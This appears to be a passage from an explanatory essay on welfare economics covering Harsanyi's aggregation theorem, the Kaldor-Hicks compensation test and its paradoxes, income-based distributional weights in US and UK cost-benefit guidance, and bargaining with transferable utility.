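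Suppose the numbers in the three-person example are now expected utilities. The theorem allows society to use equal weights, which select B, but it also allows the weights (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4), which selected C and A respectively. All three rankings satisfy every premise, and the theorem favours none of them. Two of these rankings select an outcome that the third person likes less than the start. The premises don't refer to the start or any other baseline, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone ends up at least as well off as they began.

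A premise about agreement can help settle disagreements because lotteries create new cases of agreement, as the two coin tosses did, and because the axiom of completeness requires a ranking without gaps. Someone who calls a change an improvement only when nobody loses will say that B is neither better than the start, nor worse, nor equally good. Their ranking has gaps, so it fails Harsanyi's second premise and the theorem cannot refute them. The theorem shows what form society's verdicts must take if society has a verdict on every conflict of interest, and whether it should have one is part of what they dispute.

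Getting from a weighted sum to Bentham's unweighted one requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ann is at level 3 and Ben is at level 7. Swapping their levels would be equally good, so Harsanyi's sum must stay the same. This is possible only if a rise from 3 to 7 adds as much to the sum for Ann as for Ben. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so equal rises from the same level always count equally for both. But to apply the principle, we need to know when Ann and Ben are at the same level, which is an interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi also derived equal weights in another way, using an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone.

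Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem itself involves comparisons between people. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome thinks that it assumes them and Richard Jeffrey thought that one could derive them from it. Harsanyi took a position in between. A person who accepts the premises must act as if they had compared people's utilities, just as a rational person who bets must act as if they had assigned probabilities to events, even with little evidence. Harsanyi's reading seems the best. If an official's decisions fit weights of (1, 1, 2), we can work out the exchange rate the official is using, but the decisions give us no reason to think it is the correct one.

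### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Sen objected that the theorem adds up the wrong quantity. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, and Broome warns that numbers derived from choices between gambles need not measure it. Sen granted that the numbers are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no reason to use them in every discussion of well-being. Weymark (1991) developed the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, and philosophers now usually call it the Sen–Weymark objection.

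The difference can change which option ranks first. Suppose the original numbers in the three-person example measure well-being, and all three people are cautious, so each ranks lotteries using a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. These square roots add up to about 7.9 for C, 7.6 for B, 7.3 for A and 6.7 for the start. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum then selects C, although B has more total well-being. This ranking is prioritarian, meaning that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

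Weymark added that the sum is partly a matter of notation. If we replace each person's utility *u* with e raised to the power *u*, the new numbers put the outcomes in the same order for that person, so they record that order equally well. Society's ranking of outcomes also stays the same, but its formula becomes a product instead of a sum. On this view, it is a mistake to read an ethical doctrine into the use of a sum, because that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

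The theorem keeps some ethical content even if the objection succeeds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that, given the impartiality principle, the theorem links the right attitude towards inequality with the right attitude towards risk. If a guaranteed amount of well-being is as good for a person as an even chance of double or nothing, then society should maximise total well-being. If the guaranteed amount is better, society should give priority to the worse off. One could therefore complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, but Broome points out that such neutrality is implausible at first sight.

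Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently. The objection assumes that there is already a definite fact about how large one gain in well-being is compared with another, which the lottery numbers might fail to match. Greaves doubts that there is. A cube "twice as big" as another might have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size does not settle which. She thinks "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so the older utilitarians had no precise total in mind. Harsanyi made their doctrine precise by choosing one measure among several, and then argued that the precise doctrine is true.

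One advantage of the measure he chose is that it reflects how much each change matters to the person, because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for that person's sake. Greaves sees no guarantee that a measure counting the distinguishable states of pleasure between two experiences would do the same. Other methods also build in assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state are worth a year in a better one, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this assumes the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Greaves concedes that the theorem establishes only a weighted sum, and she sets aside the problem of comparing people.

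If Greaves is right, much of the disagreement is about words. In the square-root example, Harsanyi and Sen could agree that C is better than B and still disagree about whether C has more total well-being. Either way, the third person has 4 in C instead of 5.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach and grant Sen an independent measure of well-being. They imagine a Benthamite utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being on that measure, and they assume this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Both the sum of well-being and a weighted sum of the utilities from lotteries then represent the ranking of riskless outcomes. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if both measures are continuous and people's interests vary enough, the two sums can always give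 the same ranking only if each person's lottery utility is the same as their well-being apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises, utilitarian or not, must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

The assumption about lotteries is stronger than it looks. Suppose two of the cautious people, whose utility is the square root of their well-being, can either have 5 each for certain or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 0. Both prefer the certain 5, since the square root of 5 is about 2.2 and half the square root of 10 is about 1.6. By the Pareto principle, society should prefer it too. But total well-being is 10 either way, so a utilitarian who obeys expected utility theory must be indifferent. If people are like this, no utilitarian can make the extension to lotteries that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume.

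Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could hardly apply his premises to everyone except utilitarians. This is a fair defence of Harsanyi, but a utilitarian who cares only about total well-being could treat the coin toss as a reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that rejecting one of the premises is a serious response. They also admit that their result does not determine the weights. Greaves thinks their independent measure is "uninterpreted mathematics", because there is no definite quantity for it to represent.

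### Avoiding comparisons in applied economics

The open weights also matter for routine policy analysis. Economists often use prices and sales to estimate how consumers' preferences vary, and then judge a policy by its average effect on utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue that Harsanyi's theorem does not justify this practice. In a version of the theorem for large populations, the Pareto principle implies only that society maximises some weighted average of utilities, and the weights need not match the groups' shares of the population.

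They give an example with two groups of equal size and two options, *a* and *b*. In the first group, 90% of people gain 1 unit of utility from *a* compared with *b*, and 10% lose 1. In the second, 30% gain 1 and 70% lose 1. Adding the two groups' averages gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so *a* wins. If everyone in the second group feels three times as strongly, the sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and *b* wins. Data about people's choices can't show which numbers are right, because tripling a person's utilities doesn't change what they choose. Jevons had made the same point about minds that differ in how strongly they feel.

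Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey therefore average people's choices instead of their utilities. In the example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other would choose *a*, so with equal weights the planner chooses *a* with 60% probability. They defend this with a Pareto principle for choices. If everyone is more likely to choose one option than another from a menu, the planner must be too, and the same applies to more complicated statements about probabilities on which everyone agrees. They prove that a planner satisfies this principle exactly when the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of everyone else's.

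The rule amounts to drawing a person at random and letting them choose. It needs no comparison of how strongly people feel, although someone still has to set each person's chance of being drawn. In the three-person example with equal chances, the first two people would choose B and the third would choose A. The third person then has a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of 6, so their expected utility is about 2.7, well below the 5 they start with.

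The same approach supports a measure economists can use when prices change. A person's *compensating variation* is the amount of money one could take from them after the change and leave them exactly as well off as before. It is negative if the change harms them. Economists usually average these amounts. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend also looking at the median, which a few very large gains or losses cannot dominate. They show that in a standard model of demand, when the price of a sufficiently popular product rises, the median can be below the average, which means the person in the middle loses more than the average suggests.

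The median also has a drawback, because it can conflict with Harsanyi's Pareto principle. Suppose one policy gives Ann $10 and costs Ben $1, and another does the reverse. With two people, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's definition takes the lower amount as the median, so both policies have a median of −$1 and fail the test. A coin toss between the policies gives Ann and Ben an expected gain of $4.50 each, so both would want it unless they are very cautious. Yet if both policies fail, it seems natural to reject a toss between them too.

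The median does not protect people who lose either. If the changes in the three-person example were amounts of money, B would bring gains of 9 and 3 and a loss of 4, with a median of 3. A and C both have a median of 1, so the median favours B, as the sum does. If the third person lost 400 instead of 4, the sum would no longer favour B, but the median would still be 3.

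## When gainers could compensate losers but do not

In the late 1930s, Robbins's doubts about comparing different people's utility left economists with little to say about policy, because almost every reform hurts somebody. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test in 1939 to get around this problem. Under their test, a change counts as an improvement if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation.

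### The repeal of the Corn Laws

Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, British tariffs on imported grain that kept bread expensive and farm rents high. Parliament repealed them in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the economist Roy Harrod had argued in 1938 that one could call repeal a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins thought economists had no justification for this.

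Kaldor replied that the case for repeal did not need this assumption. Suppose bread buyers gain £10 million a year and landowners lose £6 million. If the government taxed the buyers £8 million and gave it to the landowners, both groups could be better off than under the tariff. Each person judges what sum would make up for their own loss, so nobody has to compare a landowner's satisfaction with a labourer's. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually receive the money was "a political question", which economists as such had no special standing to answer (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law).

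Economists call a change that passes this test a *potential Pareto improvement*, or a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. Repeal together with a payment of £8 million is a Pareto improvement on the tariff, provided each group divides its share suitably. Repeal alone leaves the landowners £6 million worse off, and the possibility of compensation does not reduce that loss. Repeal alone passes the test because a different policy, repeal with payment, would be a Pareto improvement.

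Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, set out the same idea more fully. He compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with a great many thermometers that work on different principles. One cannot combine the readings without weights, and he saw no reason to prefer any particular set, even equal weights. But any change in prices benefits people on one side of a market and harms people on the other, so a strict ban on losses would rule out every simple reform. Hicks therefore allowed any reorganisation that would still leave a net advantage if the losers were compensated.

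Hicks was more uneasy about unpaid compensation than the term "Kaldor–Hicks criterion" suggests. He wrote that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think losers should always be compensated, because that was a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict. But he wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and to judge the effects of both before approving it. Later he also argued that losses would even out over many reforms.

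Pareto may have had the same idea 45 years earlier. In his 1894 article, as Mornati reconstructs it, he expressed each person's gain or loss as a quantity of a single good. As long as these quantities add up to more than zero, the gainers can compensate the losers, so the change should go further until the sum reaches zero. Some economists have read this as an early version of the Kaldor-Hicks test. *Pareto's compensation principle* (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou, 1999) argues that Pareto held the opposite view in that article, namely that compensation should affect the choice of policy only if it is actually paid. The question was still in dispute ten years later, when *Vilfredo Pareto's Principle of Compensation* (Kemp, 2009) defended the same reading. If that reading is right, Pareto would not have accepted Kaldor's case for repeal without payment.

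### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can rank each of two situations above the other, which is a reason to distrust it even for people who don't mind unpaid compensation.

Suppose Ann and Ben live in an economy that can be in one of two states. Each state gives them certain utilities, but redistributing goods within that state could give them different ones.

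| | Utilities of Ann and Ben | Utilities after a possible redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | (10, 4) | (5, 9) |
| State 2 | (4, 8) | (11, 5) |

Moving from state 1 to state 2 takes Ann's utility from 10 to 4 and Ben's from 4 to 8. The move passes the test because Ben could compensate Ann. Redistribution in state 2 could produce (11, 5), which is better for both than (10, 4). Once they are in state 2, moving back to state 1 also passes. Ann would gain and Ben would lose, but redistribution in state 1 could produce (5, 9), which is better for both than (4, 8). An official who followed the test would have to keep switching between the two states.

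The contradiction arises because the two states contain different goods, and which goods are more useful depends on who gets them. It does not depend on interpersonal comparisons. Every step compares Ann only with herself and Ben only with himself, so the numbers need only show the order of each person's preferences.

Suppose the economy produces only flour in state 1 and only wine in state 2. A sack of flour adds 5 to either person's utility, while a case of wine adds 7 to Ann's and 3 to Ben's. In state 1, moving one sack from Ann to Ben changes their utilities, with Ann's listed first, from (10, 4) to (5, 9). In state 2, moving one case from Ben to Ann changes them from (4, 8) to (11, 5). Wine is better to produce if Ann is to have most of the output, because she gets so much utility from it, while flour is better if Ben is to have most. But in each state most of the goods go to the person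 they suit less well, so switching to the other state and redistributing its goods could make both people better off.

Economists now call a second version of the test the Hicks test. *The Uselessness of Cost-Benefit/Kaldor-Hicks Evaluations in a General Framework* (Lozada, 2021) defines both versions. A move passes the Kaldor test if some redistribution after the move would be a Pareto improvement on the starting point. It passes the Hicks test if no redistribution at the starting point would be a Pareto improvement on the result of the move, so the losers could not have made everyone better off by paying the gainers to stay put. In the example, the move in each direction passes the Kaldor test but fails the Hicks test.

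Scitovsky's remedy was to count state 2 as better than state 1 only if the move from 1 to 2 passes the Kaldor test and the move back does not. This prevents each state from being judged better than the other, but it leaves flour and wine unranked in the example.

### Samuelson's demand

Paul Samuelson thought that Scitovsky's remedy still depended too much on how goods happened to be distributed. Suppose Ann has two more cases of wine in state 2 and Ben has two fewer, so their utilities are (18, 2) instead of (4, 8). A move from (10, 4) in the flour economy to (18, 2) passes Scitovsky's double test, because redistributing the wine could produce (11, 5), which is better for both than (10, 4), and no redistribution of the flour could give both at least as much utility as (18, 2). The total amount of wine has not changed, yet the test now favours the wine economy, which it could not rank against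 the flour economy when Ben had most of the wine. It does so even though Ben is now worse off than in either original state.

In 1950 Samuelson therefore proposed comparing all the utility distributions possible in each state. State 2 is better only if its entire utility frontier lies outside state 1's. In the example, the flour frontier is the line on which Ann's and Ben's utilities add up to 14. The wine frontier runs from about (22.7, 0) to (0, 9.7) and crosses the flour frontier at (7.5, 6.5). It lies outside the flour frontier where Ann's utility is above 7.5 and inside it where her utility is lower, so Samuelson's criterion doesn't rank the two states.

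He mainly argued against the belief that a rise in real national income shows a rise in welfare. The inference is sound for one person. If Ann's new purchases cost more at today's prices than her old ones would, she could have afforded the old ones and chose something else, so she must be better off. One can make the same comparison for a whole country by adding up everyone's purchases, but a higher total does not show whether the country's utility frontier has moved outwards.

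Samuelson's criterion avoids the contradictions, but a change that passes it can still leave someone worse off. If the economy could produce twice as much wine, its frontier would run from about (45.3, 0) to (0, 19.4) and lie entirely outside the flour frontier, so the change would pass. Ann and Ben could then end up at (43, 1). Ben would have 1 instead of 4, even though both of them could have been much better off.

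Lozada gives an even simpler example of how the basic test can fail. Suppose Ann wants only wine and has 10 bottles, while Ben wants only bread and has 10 loaves. After a change there are 12 of each, but each person gets 6 bottles and 6 loaves. Both are worse off because they now have 6 of what they want instead of 10. The change still passes the Kaldor test, in the version that Lozada takes from the economist Takashi Hayashi, because a redistribution could give Ann all 12 bottles and Ben all 12 loaves. More generally, any change that produces more of some goods and no less of the others passes that version, even if everyone ends up worse off.

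Lozada concludes from this that this version of the test gives its supporters what they have long wanted, a notion of efficiency that doesn't depend on distribution, but only by ignoring what happens to the people involved. The welfare economist J. de V. Graaff takes a milder view in *Kaldor on Welfare* (1989), where he holds that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. It seems to be no more than that. A change that passes may give a society the means to benefit everyone, which is a good reason to look for a way of sharing the gains, but passing doesn't show that the gains are worth having if they aren't shared.

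### Adding up gains in money

In practice, economists estimate each person's gain or loss in money and add the results, rather than drawing a whole society's utility frontier. Hicks suggested how to do this in his 1939 paper, when he asked whether society would lose if a firm closed. He measured the loss as the compensation customers would need for the missing product, plus the compensation workers and owners would need for any fall in their earnings.

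The compensating variation is the measure that fits Kaldor's test most closely. It is the amount one could take from a person after a change and leave them as well off as before. If these amounts add up to more than zero, the gainers seem able to pay the losers and have something left over. But in 1974 the economist Robin Boadway showed that the sum can be positive even when compensation is impossible.

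For example, Ann and Ben share 10 bottles of wine and 50 loaves of bread. Ben cares only about bread, while Ann's utility is the square root of the product of her bottles and loaves. At first Ann has all the wine and 10 loaves, and Ben has 40 loaves. Then 30 loaves move from Ben to Ann. The totals haven't changed and nothing is wasted in either situation, so both are Pareto efficient. Ann cannot fully compensate Ben and still gain, because she would have to give back all 30 loaves, which would return them both to where they started.

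The money measure, with loaves serving as money, gives a different answer. The market price of wine is the smallest number of loaves Ann would accept for a bottle. It is 1 loaf when she has as many loaves as bottles, and 4 when she has four times as many. After the change the price is 4 loaves, so Ann owns 40 loaves and wine worth another 40, or 80 in all. She would be as well off as at first with only 5 bottles and 20 loaves, since 5 times 20 equals 10 times 10. These would cost 40 loaves at the new price. Her compensating variation is 80 − 40 = 40 loaves, and Ben's is −30. The sum is +10, which looks like a surplus of 10 loaves.

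The surplus doesn't exist, because the calculation depends on Ann selling 5 bottles at 4 loaves each, and Ben, the only other person, has no use for wine. Each person's gain is measured correctly at the going price. The mistake is to assume that the price would stay the same while the gainers compensated the losers.

Moving the bread back also gives a sum of +10. Ben gains 30 loaves. Ann loses 20, because her possessions are then worth 20 loaves at the old price and she would need 40 to be as well off as before the return. This measure therefore counts both the move to Ann and its reversal as gains for society.

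The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes this as the norm. The sum of compensating variations is never negative when society moves between two efficient situations, and it is generally positive if relative prices change and people respond by buying different things. This sum gives contradictory results even more often than the Kaldor test does.

The sum is reliable if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, or if people don't switch between goods when prices change. It is also reliable if everyone has the same tastes and spends their money in the same proportions at every level of income. A new footbridge hardly affects the price of anything else, so an economist can add up its benefits with little risk of Boadway's paradox. The risk is greater with a large tariff or a tax on energy, because it directly changes prices.

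### Money totals and utility totals

Even where prices stay fixed and the sum is consistent, it is a sum of money, and adding up people's utilities can give the opposite result.

Suppose one person has an income of 100,000 and another has 20,000. Utility here stands for well-being and equals the natural logarithm of income for both of them. On this assumption, equal percentage changes in income matter equally, so an extra dollar is worth five times as much to the second person as to the first. Compare two changes:

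| Change in income | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Money total | Utility total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person gains 1,000, second loses 600 | +0.0100 | −0.0305 | +400 | −0.0205 |
| First person loses 1,000, second gains 600 | −0.0101 | +0.0296 | −400 | +0.0195 |

The first change passes the Kaldor test, because the first person could pay the second 600 and keep 400. But it lowers total utility, since a 1% rise in the first person's income adds less utility than a 3% fall in the second's removes. The second change fails the Kaldor test, because the second person's gain of 600 could not cover the first person's loss of 1,000, but it raises total utility. Neither change is a Pareto improvement, since each leaves somebody worse off.

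If the first person paid the second 800, both would be 200 better off, and the change would raise both the money total and the utility total and pass the Pareto test. So a rise in the money total does show that a better outcome is possible, as long as making the payment costs little.

Adding up dollars still involves a choice of weights. A person's small gain in dollars equals their gain in utility multiplied by the number of dollars that one unit of utility is worth to them. With logarithmic utility, this number is proportional to income. Adding dollars is therefore the same as adding utilities with weights proportional to income, so the first person's well-being counts five times as much as the second's. Hicks made a related complaint that his predecessors Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, when calculating their totals, ignored the difference in what money is worth to rich and poor, although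 by their own principles they should have considered it.

Lozada gives a harsher illustration. Suppose a rich man steals a painting that he would have paid 10,000 for and the owner would have sold for 6,000. The theft is a potential Pareto improvement, at least if we ignore its effect on other people's behaviour, because the thief could have paid the owner's price and still gained. If the thief is instead a poor man who loves the painting just as much but could never raise 6,000, the theft fails the test, because the test depends on what people can pay as well as on how much they want something.

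### Income weights in government

Governments use money totals in *cost-benefit analysis*, in which officials estimate a policy's effects on everyone in money and subtract the costs from the benefits. To bring the result closer to a utility total, they can multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight that is larger for poorer groups. The usual formula is

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^ε

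The exponent ε is the elasticity of marginal utility, which means that an extra pound is worth about ε% less when income is 1% higher. The formula comes from an iso-elastic utility function, the standard basis for such weights according to Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). If ε is 0, every weight is 1 and the result is a plain money total. If ε is 1, the weights match logarithmic utility.

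| Group's median income | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.3 (UK) | ε = 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the national median | 1 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The national median | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the national median | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The United States adopted these weights and then dropped them within 15 months. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issues Circular A-4, which sets out how federal agencies should analyse new regulations. Under the September 2003 version, agencies compare unweighted money totals and describe separately how the effects fall on different groups. On 9 November 2023, OMB issued a revised version that let agencies weight by income, with an exponent of 1.4. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining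 final rules only from 1 January 2025.

Some accounts date the government's rescission of the revision to January 2025 and others to February, because President Trump ordered it in one month and OMB carried it out in the next. On 31 January, he signed an executive order telling OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The Federal Register (2025) published the order on 6 February. OMB lists the memorandum that carried it out under 12 February, so the revision had covered those remaining final rules for about six weeks. A companion circular on federal spending programmes, A-94, contained the same weights. OMB's director, Vought (2025), revoked it on 8 April in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* and brought back the 1992 version.

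The United Kingdom has kept its distributional weights. *The Green Book (2026)*, which the UK government updated on 5 February 2026, is mandatory guidance for departments that propose significant public spending. Its chapter on distribution gives the formula above with an exponent of 1.3, an estimate based on a review of international evidence. Before applying the weights, officials must adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must also show weighted results next to unweighted ones.

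If a proposal has only small effects on distribution, officials can describe them briefly. If redistribution is one of its aims, or its effects on distribution are highly significant, they have to estimate how it affects each group's welfare. The UK government also tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a threshold, since the ratio leaves out effects that nobody can value in money.

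Suppose the national median income is 40,000 and the two people in the earlier example stand for two groups. With the British exponent, the group at 20,000 has a weight of 2.46 and the group at 100,000 has a weight of 0.30. The change that brings the richer group 1,000 and costs the poorer group 600 totals +400 unweighted and about −1,170 weighted. Any other exponent above about 0.32 would also make the weighted total negative.

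### The dispute over weights

The case for weights starts from the observation that an extra dollar usually helps a poor household more than a rich one. If a poor and a rich household suffer equally from the same polluted air, the poor one will offer less money to remove it because it has less. An unweighted analysis therefore records a smaller harm. Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, calls this a bias against people with lower incomes. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, said much of modern cost-benefit analysis has a clear empirical flaw because it ignores that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. It welcomed the 2023 revision for correcting this.

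The word "empirical" is slightly too strong. Evidence from saving or insurance can show how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as they get richer. Comparing a rich person with a different, poor person also requires assuming that the two have similar capacities for satisfaction, which Robbins would not accept as science. That assumption is reasonable for large groups, and certainly no stranger than the assumption behind unweighted dollars, that a dollar should count the same whoever gets it.

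W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on the value of reducing risks to life, attacks OMB's weights in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function*. He objects that they require society to maximise a sum of identical utility functions in which the value of extra income falls quickly as income rises. The weights give a premium to households below the median income and a considerable penalty to those above it. His main complaint, reflected in the title, is that OMB had no grounds for presenting this as society's own view of how to weigh people's interests.

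Viscusi also argues that the weights can cause substantial inefficiency when a policy protects property. With the 2023 exponent, a dollar of damage to households with half the median income counts as $2.64. An agency could justify spending $2 million of median-income taxpayers' money to prevent $1 million of damage to those households' property, although giving them $1 million in cash would make up for the damage at half the cost. For households with twice the median income, a flood wall that costs taxpayers $500,000 and saves $1 million of property fails the cost-benefit test, because the savings count as only $380,000. The owners could pay for the wall themselves and still gain, so the weights would block a potential Pareto improvement.

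Pareto had made much the same point in 1894. In an example that Mornati reports, Caius has 10 out of a total of 100, and someone wants to raise his share to 20. Interfering with production would achieve this but shrink the total to 80, leaving 60 for everyone else. A direct transfer would leave them 80.

This is a good argument for cash if cash is on offer. An agency that writes flood rules usually cannot send anyone money. If no other part of government will do so either, poorer households get either expensive help or none, and the cheaper alternative is as hypothetical as Kaldor's payment to the landowners. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the tax and benefit system actually does.

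Agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. A rule that removes a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of two million people saves two "statistical lives". OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) reports that agencies typically valued each statistical life at $10 million to $12 million as of 2022. Richer people will pay more for safety, but the agencies' standard practice is to use the same figure for people of all incomes. So they already depart from what each person would pay, and in effect apply a weight that exactly cancels the influence of income.

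Viscusi is concerned about what would happen if agencies used the evidence on how willingness to pay varies with income and then applied the official weights. Suppose that people with 1% more income will pay 0.6% more for the same reduction in risk. A person with half the median income would then pay about 0.66 times as much as someone at the median, and multiplying this by the weight of 2.64 gives 1.74. For a person with twice the median income, the weighted figure is 0.57. The same reduction in risk would count about three times as much for the poorer person, and policy would protect the richer one less. The weights exactly offset the differences in willingness to pay only if willingness to pay rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall, and Viscusi objects to assuming that it does.

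Using the same value for every life avoids this problem and seems the better rule. Income weights are used because a dollar does less for a rich person, which is no reason to think that a rich person's death is a smaller loss.

There are also practical doubts about weighting. An agency has to know the incomes of the people who finally bear each cost, and a cost the law imposes on a firm may fall on its workers, customers or owners. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham, Viscusi and colleagues, 2025) discusses such problems of modelling and data in the 2023 guidance. Equitable Growth maintains that weighting is already feasible for many federal agencies.

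The economist Glenn Blomquist takes a position between the two sides. In *Advice on guidance*, his review of the draft circular, he recommends that agencies base their main estimates on ordinary market values and report any weighted estimates as a supplement. This is close to British practice. A minister who sees both figures can tell from the unweighted +400 that the gains would be large enough to compensate the losers, and from the weighted −1,170 that without compensation the change probably does more harm than good.

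## When compensation is paid

In the three-person example, B has the largest sum but leaves the third person with 1 instead of 5. Suppose the group chooses B and the first person makes a payment to the third that lowers the first person's utility by 5 and raises the third's by 5. The utilities become (9, 8, 6). The sum is still 23, and all three people are better off than at the start.

Economists call utility *transferable* when a payment takes exactly as much utility from the payer as it gives the recipient. Payments are *balanced* when the total paid equals the total received. When utility is transferable, balanced payments can make a change benefit everyone if and only if the change raises total utility.

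### The proof in both directions

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) proves this for software agents that trade goods, but the argument works for any change.

Suppose first that everyone gains once the payments are made. Then each person's gain from the change itself is larger than the amount they pay, counting money received as a negative payment. Total gains are therefore larger than total payments. Balanced payments add up to zero, so total gains are above zero and the change raised the sum.

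Now suppose the change raises the sum. Let each person pay their own gain minus an equal share of the total gain. Anyone who loses, or gains less than an equal share, receives money. The payments balance, because the individual gains add up to the total gain and so do the equal shares. Everyone ends up ahead by one equal share, which is more than zero.

Moving from the start to B brings gains of 9, 3 and −4, a total of 8, so an equal share is about 2.67. The first person pays 6.33, the second pays 0.33 and the third receives 6.67, which leaves each of them with 7.67. The single payment of 5 also makes everyone better off, as does any balanced set of payments in which the first person pays less than 9, the second pays less than 3 and the third receives more than 4. The proof doesn't show which set of payments the three people would agree on.

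Payments also change which outcomes are efficient. A was efficient when the group could not make payments. With payments, the group can move from A to B and have the first person pay the third 5.5, which gives (8.5, 8, 6.5) and is better for everyone than (6, 6, 6). The same reasoning applies to any outcome whose sum is below the maximum, so with transferable utility an outcome is efficient only if its sum is the largest possible. Scitovsky's reversals also cannot happen, because they require two utility frontiers that cross. Here every frontier is a line or plane on which the sum is constant, so two of them never cross.

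### Bargaining with and without payments

Endriss and colleagues use this result to work out where bargaining leads. In their model, agents hold indivisible goods and make a series of deals, and each agent accepts only deals that leave it better off. If deals can include payments, bargaining always ends at a division of the goods with the largest total utility, even if no agent cares about the total. Every deal raises the total, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the goods, so bargaining must end. It cannot end at a division with a lower total, because moving to the best division would raise the total, and some set of payments would then make that move acceptable to everyone involved.

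Without payments, the agents accept a deal if it harms none of them and benefits at least one. Endriss and colleagues prove that bargaining then ends at an efficient division, but total utility may be well below the maximum. Suppose Ann owns a good that is worth 4 to her and 7 to Ben. Giving it to Ben would raise the total by 3. If he pays her 5.5, each gains 1.5. If he can't pay, Ann would lose 4, so she keeps the good and the total stays at 4.

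Bargaining without payments also maximises total utility when each good is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. An owner who values a good at 0 loses nothing by giving it to someone who values it at 1.

The result for bargaining with payments assumes that the agents can find and make any deal, however complicated. Suppose Ann owns two goods. She values the first alone at 2, the second alone at 3 and the pair at 7, while Ben values either one alone at 3 and the pair at 8. Ann would lose 4 or 5 in value by selling one good, and Ben would pay at most 3 for it. She would lose 7 by selling both and Ben would gain 8, so a price of 7.5 would leave both better off. They would never reach this deal if they negotiated over one good at a time. Endriss and colleagues show that larger deals, with any number of agents and goods, can also be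 necessary. Trading one good at a time is always enough only if goods are worth the same together as apart.

The model also assumes that everyone has enough money, which Endriss and colleagues themselves find questionable. Ben needs more than 4 in cash to buy the single good from Ann. If he has only 3 and cannot borrow, Ann keeps the good even though it is worth more to him.

### What can go wrong with payments

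The equivalence fails when money is worth more to some people than to others. As the earlier example with logarithmic utility showed, a change can then raise the money total while lowering total utility, or the reverse. If prices stay the same, whether compensation can work depends on the money total. So someone who wants to maximise total well-being will sometimes favour changes for which the losers cannot be fully compensated, such as taking money from the rich to give to the poor.

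Money cannot make up for some losses. Suppose the third person's loss of 4 under B comes from going blind, and no amount of money could raise their utility by more than 3 afterwards. Then no payment is large enough, however much the other two gain. Many people would refuse any sum for the life of their child, and money is no use to someone whom the change kills. The second half of the proof fails in such cases because it relies on giving each loser whatever utility they need to come out ahead.

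The proof also assumes that moving money costs nothing. That is true of a *lump-sum* payment, a fixed amount that does not depend on anything the payer does. To compensate losers this way, a government would have to know how much each person gains or loses. In practice it taxes things it can observe, such as income or spending, and people respond by working less or buying something else. These responses make the taxpayers worse off by more than the government collects.

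In the Corn Laws example, bread buyers gained £10 million a year from repeal and landowners lost £6 million. If each pound that reached the landowners cost the buyers £1.50, full compensation would cost £9 million and the buyers would still be £1 million better off. At £1.70 it would cost £10.2 million, more than they gained. Compensation can also change what the recipients do. If the landowners had expected a payment for every acre of wheat, they would have had a reason to plant more wheat before repeal.

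### When people can hide what a change is worth to them

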